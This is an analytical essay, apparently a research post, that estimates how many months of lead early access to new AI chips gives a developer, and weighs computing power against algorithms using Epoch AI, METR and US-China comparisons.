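After six months of early access to Vera Rubin, a developer with a million older chips might have 2% to 18% more computing power than an otherwise equal rival. The time the rival would need to catch up depends on how fast its computing power grows. Closing an 18% gap would take 21 months if the rival's computing power grew by 10% a year, but about six weeks if it quadrupled every year.

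### Turning a ratio into months

The months of lead are the time a follower needs, at its usual rate of growth, to reach the leader's present position. Suppose the rival multiplies its computing power by a factor g each year. After t months, it has g^(t/12) times what it has now. Setting that equal to the leader's present computing power and solving for t gives:

months of lead = 12 × ln(leader's computing power ÷ rival's computing power) ÷ ln(g)

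ln is the natural logarithm. The lead depends only on the ratio of the two developers' computing power, so 5 million chips against 4 million gives the same lead as 500 against 400. If g is 4, a developer with twice its rival's computing power is six months ahead, and one with four times as much is a year ahead.

*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year. OpenAI disclosed that its data centers had 0.2 GW of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, so capacity roughly tripled each year. The rest of the growth came from newer chips, which did about a third more work per watt. OpenAI's computing power therefore grew mainly because it added hardware, and less because the hardware improved.

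Spending figures fit this estimate. Josh You of Epoch AI found in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending on computing power is tripling every year. If each dollar also buys 30% more computing power each year, Epoch's long-run average, then OpenAI's computing power grows 3.9-fold a year. Anthropic's spending is growing faster. It spent $433 million on computing power and infrastructure in 2023, and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

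### An illustration with two equal developers

Consider an invented example. Two developers each have 2 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Both are growing fourfold a year, so each would normally add another 2 million in the next six months. During those months, only the leader can get a new generation of chips. It buys as many chips as its rival, but each of them does more work. (The example counts the work that chips actually do rather than their rated speed.)

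| What happens in the six months | Leader (millions) | Rival (millions) | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's new chips are 1.5 times as powerful | 5 | 4 | 1.9 months |
| Leader's new chips are twice as powerful | 6 | 4 | 3.5 months |
| Leader gets only older chips, rival gets none | 4 | 2 | 6.0 months |
| Leader's new chips are 1.5 times as powerful, rival gets none | 5 | 2 | 7.9 months |

The median gain in Vera Rubin's training tests is 1.5-fold, and the best is twofold. Six months of exclusive access to a new design therefore gives a developer a lead of about two to three and a half months, even if every chip it adds is new.

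Denying the rival any chips at all has a much larger effect. Of the 7.9 months of lead in the last case, 6.0 come from the rival having stopped growing and only 1.9 from the leader's better chips. If the rival kept buying older chips, the leader would need chips four times as powerful as the rival's to get the same lead.

The leader doesn't have to cut its rival off completely, either. If it took 22% of the older chips the rival had planned to buy, it would have 4.44 million H100-equivalents to the rival's 3.56 million. That is also a lead of 1.9 months, even though neither developer would have any next-generation chips. A large allocation of older chips can therefore give as long a lead as exclusive access to the newest ones.

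No known contract comes close to total denial, and a rival with money could rent hardware. Epoch AI estimates that the Colossus 1 data center, which Anthropic rents, is equivalent to about 300,000 H100s. One lease of that size would cut the 7.9-month lead to 6.7 months, but it would be expensive. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2.

Real developers don't start from the same position. Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind has a wide range, so OpenAI could have been anywhere from 4.8 months ahead to 3.1 months behind at the end of 2025. Both of those gaps are larger than the 1.9-month lead that a typical new generation gives in the example, so a head start might only narrow an existing gap.

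### How the lead fades

Suppose the exclusivity window closes after six months and both developers can then buy the same chips. The leader has 5 million H100-equivalents and the rival has 4 million. Over the next year each adds 12 million, enough to keep the rival's stock growing fourfold a year. The leader ends the year with 17 million and the rival with 16 million, a lead of half a month.

The leader keeps its extra million chips, but its lead in months shrinks as both fleets grow. Since the fleets double roughly every six months, the lead halves about every six months. The developer denied all new chips also catches up quickly once it can buy again. If it has 2 million chips to the leader's 5 million and both add 12 million, the totals become 14 million and 17 million, and the lead shrinks from 7.9 months to 1.7.

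The assumption that each developer adds the same number of chips is a strong one. If each instead quadrupled its own fleet, the ratio between the fleets would stay the same, and so would the lead. That could happen if the leader's early advantage brought in enough extra revenue to buy more chips than its rivals.

### How the result changes with the assumptions

The next table changes one assumption at a time, starting from the case with chips 1.5 times as powerful.

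| Changed assumption | Leader (millions) | Rival (millions) | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 4.0 | 1.9 months |
| Only half of the leader's additions are new chips | 4.5 | 4.0 | 1.0 month |
| The leader's new chips start work two months late | 4.0 | 4.0 | None |
| The rival buys 25% more of the older chips | 5.0 | 4.5 | 0.9 months |
| The rival buys 50% more of the older chips | 5.0 | 5.0 | None |
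| Power limits both, and a new chip needs 1.5 times as much | 4.0 | 4.0 | None |
| Both grow threefold a year | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.1 months |
| Both grow 2.5-fold a year | 3.7 | 3.2 | 2.2 months |
| Each puts all its newest chips into one training run | 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.5 months |

Slow early production is the most likely problem. A vendor rarely has enough new chips in the first months to fill a frontier developer's whole order, so the developer keeps buying older ones. In the Vera Rubin example with a million older chips, the 2% to 6% training advantage gives a lead of only five to fifteen days. Moving inference to the new chips extends the lead to between two and six weeks.

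Late installation is just as damaging. The leader in the table adds half a million H100-equivalents a month, so a two-month delay leaves it a million short, which erases its entire advantage. The rival may have no such delay, because its technicians already know the design they are installing.

A rival can cancel the advantage of a better design by buying more old chips, but in a shortage those chips may not be available. The vendor may be moving production to the new generation, and other buyers are bidding for what remains. Epoch AI noted in May 2026 that GPU rental prices had risen by about 30% that year.

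When electricity is the limit, a chip that needs 1.5 times the power gives the leader an advantage only if it does more than 1.5 times the work. If it did twice the work, the lead would be 1.3 months.

Growth in the leading developers' computing power could well slow down. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. If they had 20% and quadrupled their computing power every year while the world's tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, their computing power could grow only about as fast as the world's supply. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the amount of new computing power the industry installs each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year.

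Slower growth has two effects that nearly cancel out in the table. The rival takes longer to close a given gap, but both developers also add fewer chips during the exclusivity window, so the gap is smaller. The lead grows noticeably only if growth slows after the window closes. In that case the leader has 5 million H100-equivalents to the rival's 4 million, and a rival growing 2.5-fold a year needs 2.9 months to catch up. Also, if the two developers used most of the world's chips, most of the extra chips one obtained would come from the other's supply.

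In the last row, each developer uses its newest chips for a single training run and runs everything else on its older ones. Because the old chips no longer dilute the difference, the lead in training rises to 3.5 months. Developers normally spread their computing power more widely. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes in one of its calculations that training gets a tenth of the computing power a developer uses for research and development.

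If the rival kept to that habit, the leader's run could be many times larger than the rival's. But most of that difference would come from the leader concentrating its chips, which the rival could also do.

All these cases use training gains, but new chips usually help more with inference. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while its 8-bit computing power, the basis of H100-equivalents, grew 2.6-fold. If the leader's new chips were three times as fast at inference, the leader would have the equivalent of 8 million older chips to its rival's 4 million. The rival would need six months to catch up if its capacity grew fourfold a year, or about five and a half months if it grew 4.6-fold. This lead would let the developer serve more users or run more agents, but it would improve the next model only if some of that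 capacity went to research.

### When a deadline makes a small lead decisive

A training run is worth little until it is nearly finished, but the formula assumes that a developer can use computing power in any amount. Suppose a run needs a total of 12 million H100-equivalent months. The leader, whose newest chips equal 3 million H100s, finishes in four months, and the rival, with the equivalent of 2 million, finishes in six. If nothing depends on the exact date, the only effect is that the rival gets its model two months later.

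Suppose a large customer will choose a supplier in five months. The leader finishes training a month before that date, and the rival finishes a month after it. If the next such contract is a year away, the rival loses a year of that customer's business because its training took two months longer.

Only the leader can meet the five-month deadline if the run takes between 10 million and 15 million H100-equivalent-months. The rival's cluster can finish a run of up to 10 million in that time, and the leader's can finish one of up to 15 million. But the rival could still finish the 12-million run on time by moving older chips equivalent to 400,000 H100s from other work, which would give it the 2.4 million H100-equivalents it needs. It would miss the deadline only if it couldn't connect those chips to the cluster efficiently or couldn't spare them from serving customers.

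Developers have a reason to limit the length of their training runs even when no customer is waiting. A developer largely fixes its method and cluster when a run starts, while better ones keep becoming available. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that better algorithms multiply the value of a given amount of computing power by about 3.5 a year. If the amount of computing power also grows fourfold a year, a new run has about 14 times as much effective computing power as one started a year earlier.

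At that rate, the best length for a run is 12 ÷ ln(14), or about four and a half months. A developer planning a longer run would get a better model by the same date if it started later. The estimate of algorithmic progress is very uncertain, and its range implies a best length of 2.4 to 5.8 months.

This limit is less strict than a customer's deadline. The rival in the example could still train for six months, or wait a few weeks and start with a better method, and either way it would finish about two months after the leader. The effect is larger if the rival's computing power grows in jumps. A developer whose next big data center opens in nine months can't get a slightly larger cluster by waiting a few weeks, and it might have to wait the full nine months to start a run that is far too big for its present site.

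Inference has similar thresholds. A product that needed answers as fast as those in Nvidia's Kimi K3 test might be profitable on Vera Rubin but too expensive to run on the GB300.

### Why a month of computing power is not a month of capability

METR, a research organization that tests AI models, tracks progress with a measure called the time horizon. It hires skilled professionals and times them on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks take people longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this is a measure of difficulty, not of how long a model can work by itself.

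In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or 110 days (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Progress has sped up compared with METR's (2026) January estimates, which put the doubling time at about 196 days over its whole record and 131 days since 2023.

At this rate, time horizons grow by about 45% in 1.9 months, nearly double in 3.5 months, and grow 4.6-fold in 7.9 months. But a developer with one of these leads in computing power isn't necessarily ahead by that much in time horizons, because its rival may have equally good training methods and data, which account for much of the progress that METR measures.

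Whitfill and colleagues estimated the effect of training compute alone by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, because the models in each family share nearly the same methods. Across 30 data points, the time horizon rose roughly in proportion to training compute raised to the power 0.45. Doubling training compute therefore lengthened the time horizon by about 37%.

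At that rate, fourfold growth in computing power would lengthen time horizons only 1.9-fold in a year. METR's doubling time implies roughly tenfold growth. Computing power alone therefore explains about 27% of the progress (measured in doublings), and a lead of one month in computing power is worth about eight days of capability:

| Leader's computing power relative to rival's | Lead in computing power | Lead in capability with equal methods |
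|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 1.9 months | 0.5 months |
| 1.5 times | 3.5 months | 1.0 month |
| 2.5 times | 7.9 months | 2.2 months |

These capability leads are probably too low if the window is long, because a developer can use the extra chips for experiments that improve its algorithms. In Whitfill and colleagues' main model, algorithms improve only through experiments. Under one published estimate of how strong this effect is, the leads in the last column would eventually roughly double, unless the rival also learned the new algorithms.

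Other problems could make the table overstate the gains from extra chips. Both model families are old, and the gains from computing power leveled off somewhat among the largest models. Adjusting for how efficiently the developers had trained the models improved the fit, but some of the leveling off remained, and it may continue at today's scale.

Comparing the United States and China gives a rough check. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the real American advantage is about nine times as much AI computing power, rather than a few months of research. If computing power grows fourfold a year, a ninefold advantage is a lead of 19 months, which the same conversion turns into about five months of capability. Countries divide their chips among many developers and uses, so the match with "a few months" may be partly luck. Parrack also expects computing power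 to matter more as AI improves, because whoever has more of it can run more AI researchers.

Time horizons are an uneven scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for an AI than tasks that take people two minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The scale is more regular above 30 minutes, and the best public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours, so this problem affects the history of the trend more than it affects leads today.

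The trend is also more reliable than any single model's score. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, a difference equal to more than four months of progress at the current pace.

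Such an error would have a similar effect on two models tested on the same tasks, so a comparison between them is more reliable than either score. But the 1.9-month head start in computing power would make the leader's time horizon only about 11% longer if both developers used the same methods. That is 16 days of progress, and METR usually needs at least one to two weeks to test a model.

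## Whether computing power or algorithms decide who leads

A typical head start in hardware puts a developer ahead only if its algorithms are about as good as its rival's. If the rival's algorithms are much better, the head start may be worth nothing. The value of exclusive hardware therefore depends on how much of a developer's position comes from its chips and how much from its algorithms, which here include everything that raises algorithmic efficiency, such as better training data.

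### The two positions

People who stress computing power argue that methods spread between developers in a way that chips don't. Researchers publish papers and change employers, and developers study each other's products, so everyone soon knows roughly the same techniques. The developer with the most chips can then do the most with those techniques.

People who stress algorithms often point to the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Its DeepSeek-V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.8 million GPU-hours to train on H800s, Hopper chips whose connections Nvidia had slowed to comply with American export rules. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier, took about 31 million GPU-hours on H100s. V3 beat the Meta model on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests, and SemiAnalysis gives V3 a combined score of 94.1, against 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Better methods thus reduced the GPU time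 DeepSeek needed by a factor of about 11, much more than the 1.4x to 2x gain in training from Vera Rubin.

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year, but argued that the United States would keep its real advantage, enough chips to use AI throughout its economy. Chinese models were still some months behind in December 2026, but the distinction between model quality and chip supply is useful because a developer with enough chips can lose the lead in quality and still serve far more users than anyone else.

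### A study of 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure the two inputs separately. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test covering many subjects. They estimated the training compute (the total arithmetic that went into training) from the size of the model and the amount of training text. Then they fitted this equation:

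log-odds of the score = constant + b × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones, so a score of 50% becomes 0 and a score of 85% becomes about 1.7. The period effect represents methods that spread through the whole field. The developer effect, or "secret sauce," is whatever one company consistently does better than others. The remainder is specific to each model.

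Ten times as much training compute added 0.79 to the log-odds. Improvements in shared methods between the first and last periods cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5.

To explain progress at the frontier, the researchers compared the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Llama 2 70B scored 30% and GPT-4.5 scored 85%, with about 5,000 times as much training compute.

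| Source of the change | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Methods shared across the field | +0.7 |
| Differences between the two developers | +0.3 |
| Differences peculiar to the two models | −1.3 |
| Total (the parts are rounded) | +2.5 |

By this account, extra compute alone would have produced more than the whole improvement. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of frontier performance to compute and conclude that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without better access to it.

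That conclusion needs some caution because the comparison uses only two models and relies on an outsider's estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute, which OpenAI has never published. When the researchers excluded every model with this kind of estimate, they still found that compute was the main cause. But compute had a smaller estimated effect among the 61 largest models from major developers, where a tenfold increase in compute added only 0.47 to the log-odds. At that rate, a 5,000-fold increase would explain about 70% of the improvement.

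A bigger problem is that the study mostly explains why models in 2025 were better than models in 2022. A race depends on how developers compare at one moment, when their compute differs by much less than 5,000-fold. If one developer trains its model with 1.7 times as much compute as its rival, the equation predicts an extra 0.18 in log-odds. That would raise a score of 85% to about 87%, a gain that a modest difference in skill could easily cancel.

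The study's estimates are too imprecise to show who has that skill. They put OpenAI at about 10 times the efficiency of small developers, Anthropic at 9 times and SpaceXAI at 13 times, but none of the three differs reliably from the small developers or from one another. For OpenAI, the range within one standard error of the estimate runs from 1.4 to 79 times.

Models from the same developer also vary widely in how much they get from their compute. After accounting for developer and date, Mertens and colleagues found that a model at the 90th percentile got 41 times as much as one at the 10th. Some of this variation reflects specialization or fine-tuning for particular tasks, but it also suggests that developers can't fully predict how well a training run will turn out.

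"Secret sauce" is also too flattering a name for the developer effect, which includes good data and the use of larger "teacher" models. A company can therefore score well by learning from someone else's model. Microsoft, which trained its small Phi models partly on text generated by larger ones, is estimated to be about 61 times as efficient as small developers. The estimate for DeepSeek is only 2.3 times, which is hard to reconcile with its reputation.

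The study leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because the data don't show how much computing power that takes. Adding ten of them made frontier progress look less dependent on scale, though scale remained the largest factor. Since then, developers have put much more effort into reasoning and reinforcement learning.

The estimate also depends on the test. Computing power alone explains only about 27% of recent progress on METR's time horizons. MMLU-Pro depends heavily on knowledge, and a bigger model can store more of it. Long software tasks depend more on how developers train a model after it has learned the basics. The estimates of 80% to 90% and 27% can therefore both be roughly right.

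### Algorithms that work better at large scale

An earlier study attributed more of the progress to algorithms. Using data on hundreds of published models, Ho and colleagues' *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that a model in 2023 needed about 22,000 times less training compute than a model in 2012 to perform equally well, because methods had improved. Over roughly the same period, the compute that developers used grew about ten-million-fold. Measured in doublings, algorithms therefore supplied nearly 40% of the combined gain.

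The estimate treats everything that extra compute doesn't explain as algorithmic progress, without identifying the algorithms. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify them by training small models with and without particular improvements and measuring how much compute each one saved. Most saved less than half the compute. Together, the tested improvements made training 7.9 times as efficient, well below the 21.7 times expected from multiplying their separate gains. Even with generous estimates for the methods they didn't test, the total gain was less than 100-fold.

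Repeating the comparison at different sizes revealed most of the missing gain. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, replaced an older design called the LSTM after 2017. The Transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target, and 29 times less to reach a harder target, which takes a larger training run. If the trend continued up to the large training runs of 2023, the saving would be 352-fold.

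A second improvement also works better at scale. Developers once made their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on, and correcting the balance reduced the computing power needed by another factor of 3.7. The remaining improvements contributed a factor of about 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains come to roughly 3,400, which is short of 22,000 but much closer to it than 100 is. The two improvements that depend on scale account for 88% of the total, measured in doublings.

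If this is right, a developer with few chips gets less from a published idea than a developer with many. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the difference with two simple models, in which C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute:

usual model: C = A × T

extreme scale-dependent model: C = (the smaller of A and T) × T

Suppose algorithm quality (A) is 5 and compute (T) is 3. In the usual model, doubling A doubles capability from 15 to 30. In the second model, doubling A leaves capability at 9, because the developer doesn't have enough compute to use the better algorithms. Raising T to 5 would increase capability to 25.

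Real algorithms are far less extreme, and the effect is small for a lead of a few months. Between the easy target and the runs of 2023, training compute grew about 13-million-fold while the Transformer's advantage grew from 8-fold to 352-fold. The advantage therefore grew by about 17% with each doubling of compute. At that rate, a developer with 25% more computing power than its rival would get only about 5% more from the same algorithm.

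The extrapolation is also very long, since the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, about one fourteen-thousandth as many as Llama 3.1 405B. Ho and colleagues had tested for gains that depend on scale and judged them negligible, so the two papers disagree. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* accepts the newer finding but explains it differently. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large scale because they expected to have more chips every year. With a fixed supply of chips, they might have looked for and found different ones.

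Gundlach and colleagues can't show which developer has the best methods, because they tested published ideas that anyone can use. They also stopped at 2023 and ran no experiments on training data or reinforcement learning. A frontier developer's private advantage, if it has one, probably lies in those areas.

### Comparing the leading developers

Epoch AI has estimated how much computing power each of the five large American developers could use at the end of 2025. The figures are in millions of H100-equivalents.

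| Developer | Estimate | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 | Its own figure for data center power |
| Anthropic | Probably 1 or more | An internal OpenAI memo; about 0.5 at one Amazon campus in Indiana |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 to 0.7 | About 0.55 at its two Colossus sites |
| Google DeepMind | Uncertain, probably less than half of Google's total | Google had about 4 installed, and half went to its cloud business |
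| Meta's AI lab | Uncertain, probably less than OpenAI | Meta owned 2.3, but needed many for advertisements and feeds |

A year later, the order of the models had changed. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on December 3, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score of any public model on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. On Epoch AI's index, it was roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic had therefore caught up with or passed a developer that had started the year with more chips.

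OpenAI's advantage in computing power was never very large, so this is less clearly a victory for algorithms than it first appears. According to the memo, Anthropic had 1.4 GW of power capacity and OpenAI had 1.9 GW, about 1.4 times as much. Measured in H100-equivalents, the ratio was 1.7 if Anthropic had exactly 1 million. With equal methods, an advantage of that size would put OpenAI about three to five weeks ahead in capability. Anthropic could have made up the difference with slightly better training, or by giving more of its chips to research and fewer to free users.

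Anthropic's computing power also grew quickly during 2026. In both 2024 and 2025, it spent a little over 40% as much on cloud computing as OpenAI. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026, an average of $12.5 billion a quarter. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, about 80% of that average. Some forecasters expected each company to have 5 to 6 GW by the end of the year. Anthropic may have had almost as much computing power as OpenAI by the time it trained Fable 5.2.

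The order of events still somewhat supports the view that algorithms matter more. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, largely because customers wanted its models for coding. It then signed several large contracts for more chips in April and May. Anthropic had fewer chips, but it made a product good enough to pay for more. That would have been much harder if it had started with a tenth of OpenAI's computing power.

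SpaceXAI is a better example of how little a developer can achieve with chips alone. By November 2026, its parent company SpaceX had the world's largest AI data center, Colossus 2, with over 1 million H100-equivalents, but SpaceXAI did not have the best model. SpaceX had also rented out Colossus 1, which had supplied nearly half of SpaceXAI's computing power at the end of 2025. If SpaceXAI had believed more chips would put it in the lead, it would probably have kept Colossus 1, unless SpaceX badly needed the rent.

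Meta had more chips than OpenAI at the end of 2025, although its AI lab probably did not. In late 2025, Meta offered top researchers enormous pay packages and promised them as much computing power as anyone in the industry, so it evidently thought chips were not its main shortage. In May 2026, Epoch AI still described Meta as spending heavily to catch up. Google did not have the top score in December either, despite its huge stock of chips, but Google DeepMind may have had no more chips to work with than OpenAI.

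*The State of Open Source AI* (Mozilla, 2026) reports that on September 1, 2026, the four highest-ranked models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index were closed, meaning only their developers control the weights (the numbers that make up a model). The next four were open-weight models, which anyone can download. So at least one of the five large American developers had no closed model ranked above the best open one, even though each of the five probably has more computing power than any Chinese developer.

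These cases suggest that a frontier developer needs a lot of computing power, but that above some threshold the ranking depends on other factors. No developer with fewer than about a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 had the top model a year later. Five companies are too few to locate the threshold, which rises each year as everyone's computing power grows.

### Chinese developers

Chinese developers are the hardest test of the view that chips decide the race. At the end of 2025, all Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power, or about a million H100-equivalents, which was less than OpenAI alone had.

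Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. They counted and measured the cooling units in satellite images, because a building's cooling limits how much power its chips can use. They estimated that four buildings could supply 286 MW to computers, and that the chips running in three of them equaled 81,000 H100s, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. Only two other Chinese sites seemed likely to match the site. Colossus 2 had about 14 times as much computing power, and OpenAI had 21 times as much at the end of 2025.

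Chinese developers also have less money to spend. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone, according to Brookings. Huawei can't quickly replace Nvidia either. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will produce about 4% of Nvidia's total computing power.

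DeepSeek, which others cite as proof that algorithms matter more than computing power, has said that chips hold it back. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. In its technical report on DeepSeek-V3.2, a year after V3, the company wrote that the model had less world knowledge than leading closed models because it was trained with less compute. The company planned to fix this with a larger training run.

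Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* reports that Liang spoke in unusual detail about DeepSeek's computing infrastructure and Huawei's systems in a longer statement that leaked in 2026. It also examines a claim by Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. If those chips were as fast as Huawei's 910C, the cluster equaled about 38,000 H100s, or 2% of what OpenAI had.

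### How far behind the Chinese models are

The best Chinese models are mostly open-weight, so studies of open models give a fair idea of how far behind they are. Raschka counted the days from when a public closed model first scored as high as an open model to when the open model's weights were released. Kimi K3.1 Pro, by the Chinese start-up Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026. By December 3, 93 days had passed since a closed model first scored as high. DeepSeek-R1 had been 130 days behind at its release, and Kimi K3 95 days.

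Other studies have measured the gap with different tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* tested cyber capabilities, and *How far behind are open models?* combined 17 benchmarks.

| Measure | Gap between open and closed models |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index, December 3, 2026 (Raschka) | 3 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, average since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
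| METR's time horizons (Mozilla) | 4.4 months |
| Nine public benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 4 to 6 months |
| Cybersecurity tests (Barry) | 6 to 7 months |
| Eight private benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8 to 10 months |

The gap is about twice as large on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see. Developers can prepare models for public tests, deliberately or by accident, so the lower figures probably understate how far the open models trail. Dan Wang, writing in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts the American lead at six to nine months. Closed developers may also have stronger unreleased models, which would make every figure in the table too low.

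The gap of three to ten months is close to what such a large difference in chips would predict, though it looks small. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, calls it surprising that the closed models' margin did not grow. But the conversion that turned a ninefold advantage for the United States into about five months of capability gives a gap of seven months for a developer with a twentieth of OpenAI's computing power, and nine months for one with a fiftieth. Each further halving of computing power adds only about 1.6 months to the gap, because capability grows slowly with compute.

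The Chinese case therefore requires only that Chinese algorithms be about as good as American ones. But we still need to explain how companies with far fewer chips for experiments developed algorithms that good.

Amazon has far more chips than Moonshot, yet on December 3 its Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind the closed frontier and about three months behind Moonshot. Amazon may have given Ergo only a small share of its chips, but Moonshot's lead is hard to explain by computing power alone.

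### Copied models and borrowed chips

Some of the skill may come from the leaders through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model to imitate a stronger model's answers. Anthropic said in February 2026 that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

Even that many exchanges could not replace ordinary training. If each contained 1,000 tokens, they would total 16 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the text on which DeepSeek trained V3. They would be more useful late in training, when a developer teaches a model to reason, write code and use tools. A good example of a difficult task can spare the follower many failed attempts, each of which uses computing power, so distillation reduces the follower's need for chips as well as for new ideas.

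American companies have been making distillation harder. In November 2026, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) listed this crackdown and export controls among the reasons Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. If the gap widens after the crackdown, that would suggest copying mattered a good deal, but chip supplies are tightening at the same time and would widen it too. Anthropic has urged the government to act against both distillation and Chinese access to chips. It competes with the Chinese developers, so its account of how much they copy is not neutral.

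Copying can bring a developer close to the leader but not ahead of it, because there is no better model to copy. A developer that relies on copying also has to wait for each new model to come out, so it would probably stay a few months behind.

Chinese developers also use many more chips than Chinese companies officially own. They will have access to about 1 million H100-equivalents through foreign clouds in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to a *South China Morning Post* report cited by ServerNews's *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). That would roughly double the amount they own. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented.

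Smuggling may add as much again. Nanos, Patel and Sherman report in *No Red Flags* (2026) that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. At OpenAI's ratio of chips to power, that would be about 1.3 million H100-equivalents. The estimate for 2024 was only 100,000 smuggled chips, so either smuggling has grown enormously or one of the figures is badly wrong.

If both sources are as large as these reports suggest, China's real computing power is about three times the official figure, and the gap predicted by the conversion would be about two and a half months shorter. Hidden chips could explain part of the Chinese developers' success, but these developers would still have much less computing power than the American leaders.

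This supply may be shrinking. Downing (2026) reports in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that Nvidia has set its overseas cloud partners a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers, and that the black-market price of a rack of B300 chips has reached $2.8 million.

Open weights give Chinese developers another way to use foreign chips. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American hardware helps Chinese models spread. When a cloud company downloads a Chinese model and runs it for customers, the developer doesn't have to supply the chips. OpenAI used about half of its computing power to serve users in 2025. A developer that leaves most of the serving to others can use a larger share of its own chips for research, so the gap in computing power for research is smaller than the totals suggest.

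### Why the two inputs are hard to separate

Developers use computing power to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Suppose a developer has four times as many chips as its rival. It uses them for a training run four times as large and for experiments that make its methods twice as efficient. Its model has eight times its rival's effective compute, or three doublings. An analyst who sees only the final training runs will credit two of the doublings to computing power and one to algorithms, although all three came from the extra chips.

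The same numbers can also arise in the opposite way. A developer hires better researchers, who make its methods twice as efficient. Its product improves, customers pay more for it, and the developer uses the money to buy four times as many chips. In this case, better algorithms led to all three doublings, one in efficiency and two in the number of chips. Anthropic's rise in 2026 looks partly like this.

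Chips also help a developer judge which ideas are good. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an algorithm that works best at large scale may look ordinary in a small experiment, or even worse than the algorithm it should replace. A developer with few chips may discard it. Wang adds that researchers, including many from China, move to American companies partly because they will get more computing power there.

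However, ideas spread beyond the developer that paid for them. If the leader runs a thousand experiments and its rivals learn the result from a paper, a former employee or the finished model, the leader has paid for research that helps them all. In statistical studies, the improvement will then appear to come from shared methods, even though it depended on experiments run on the leader's chips.

### What a clean test would look like

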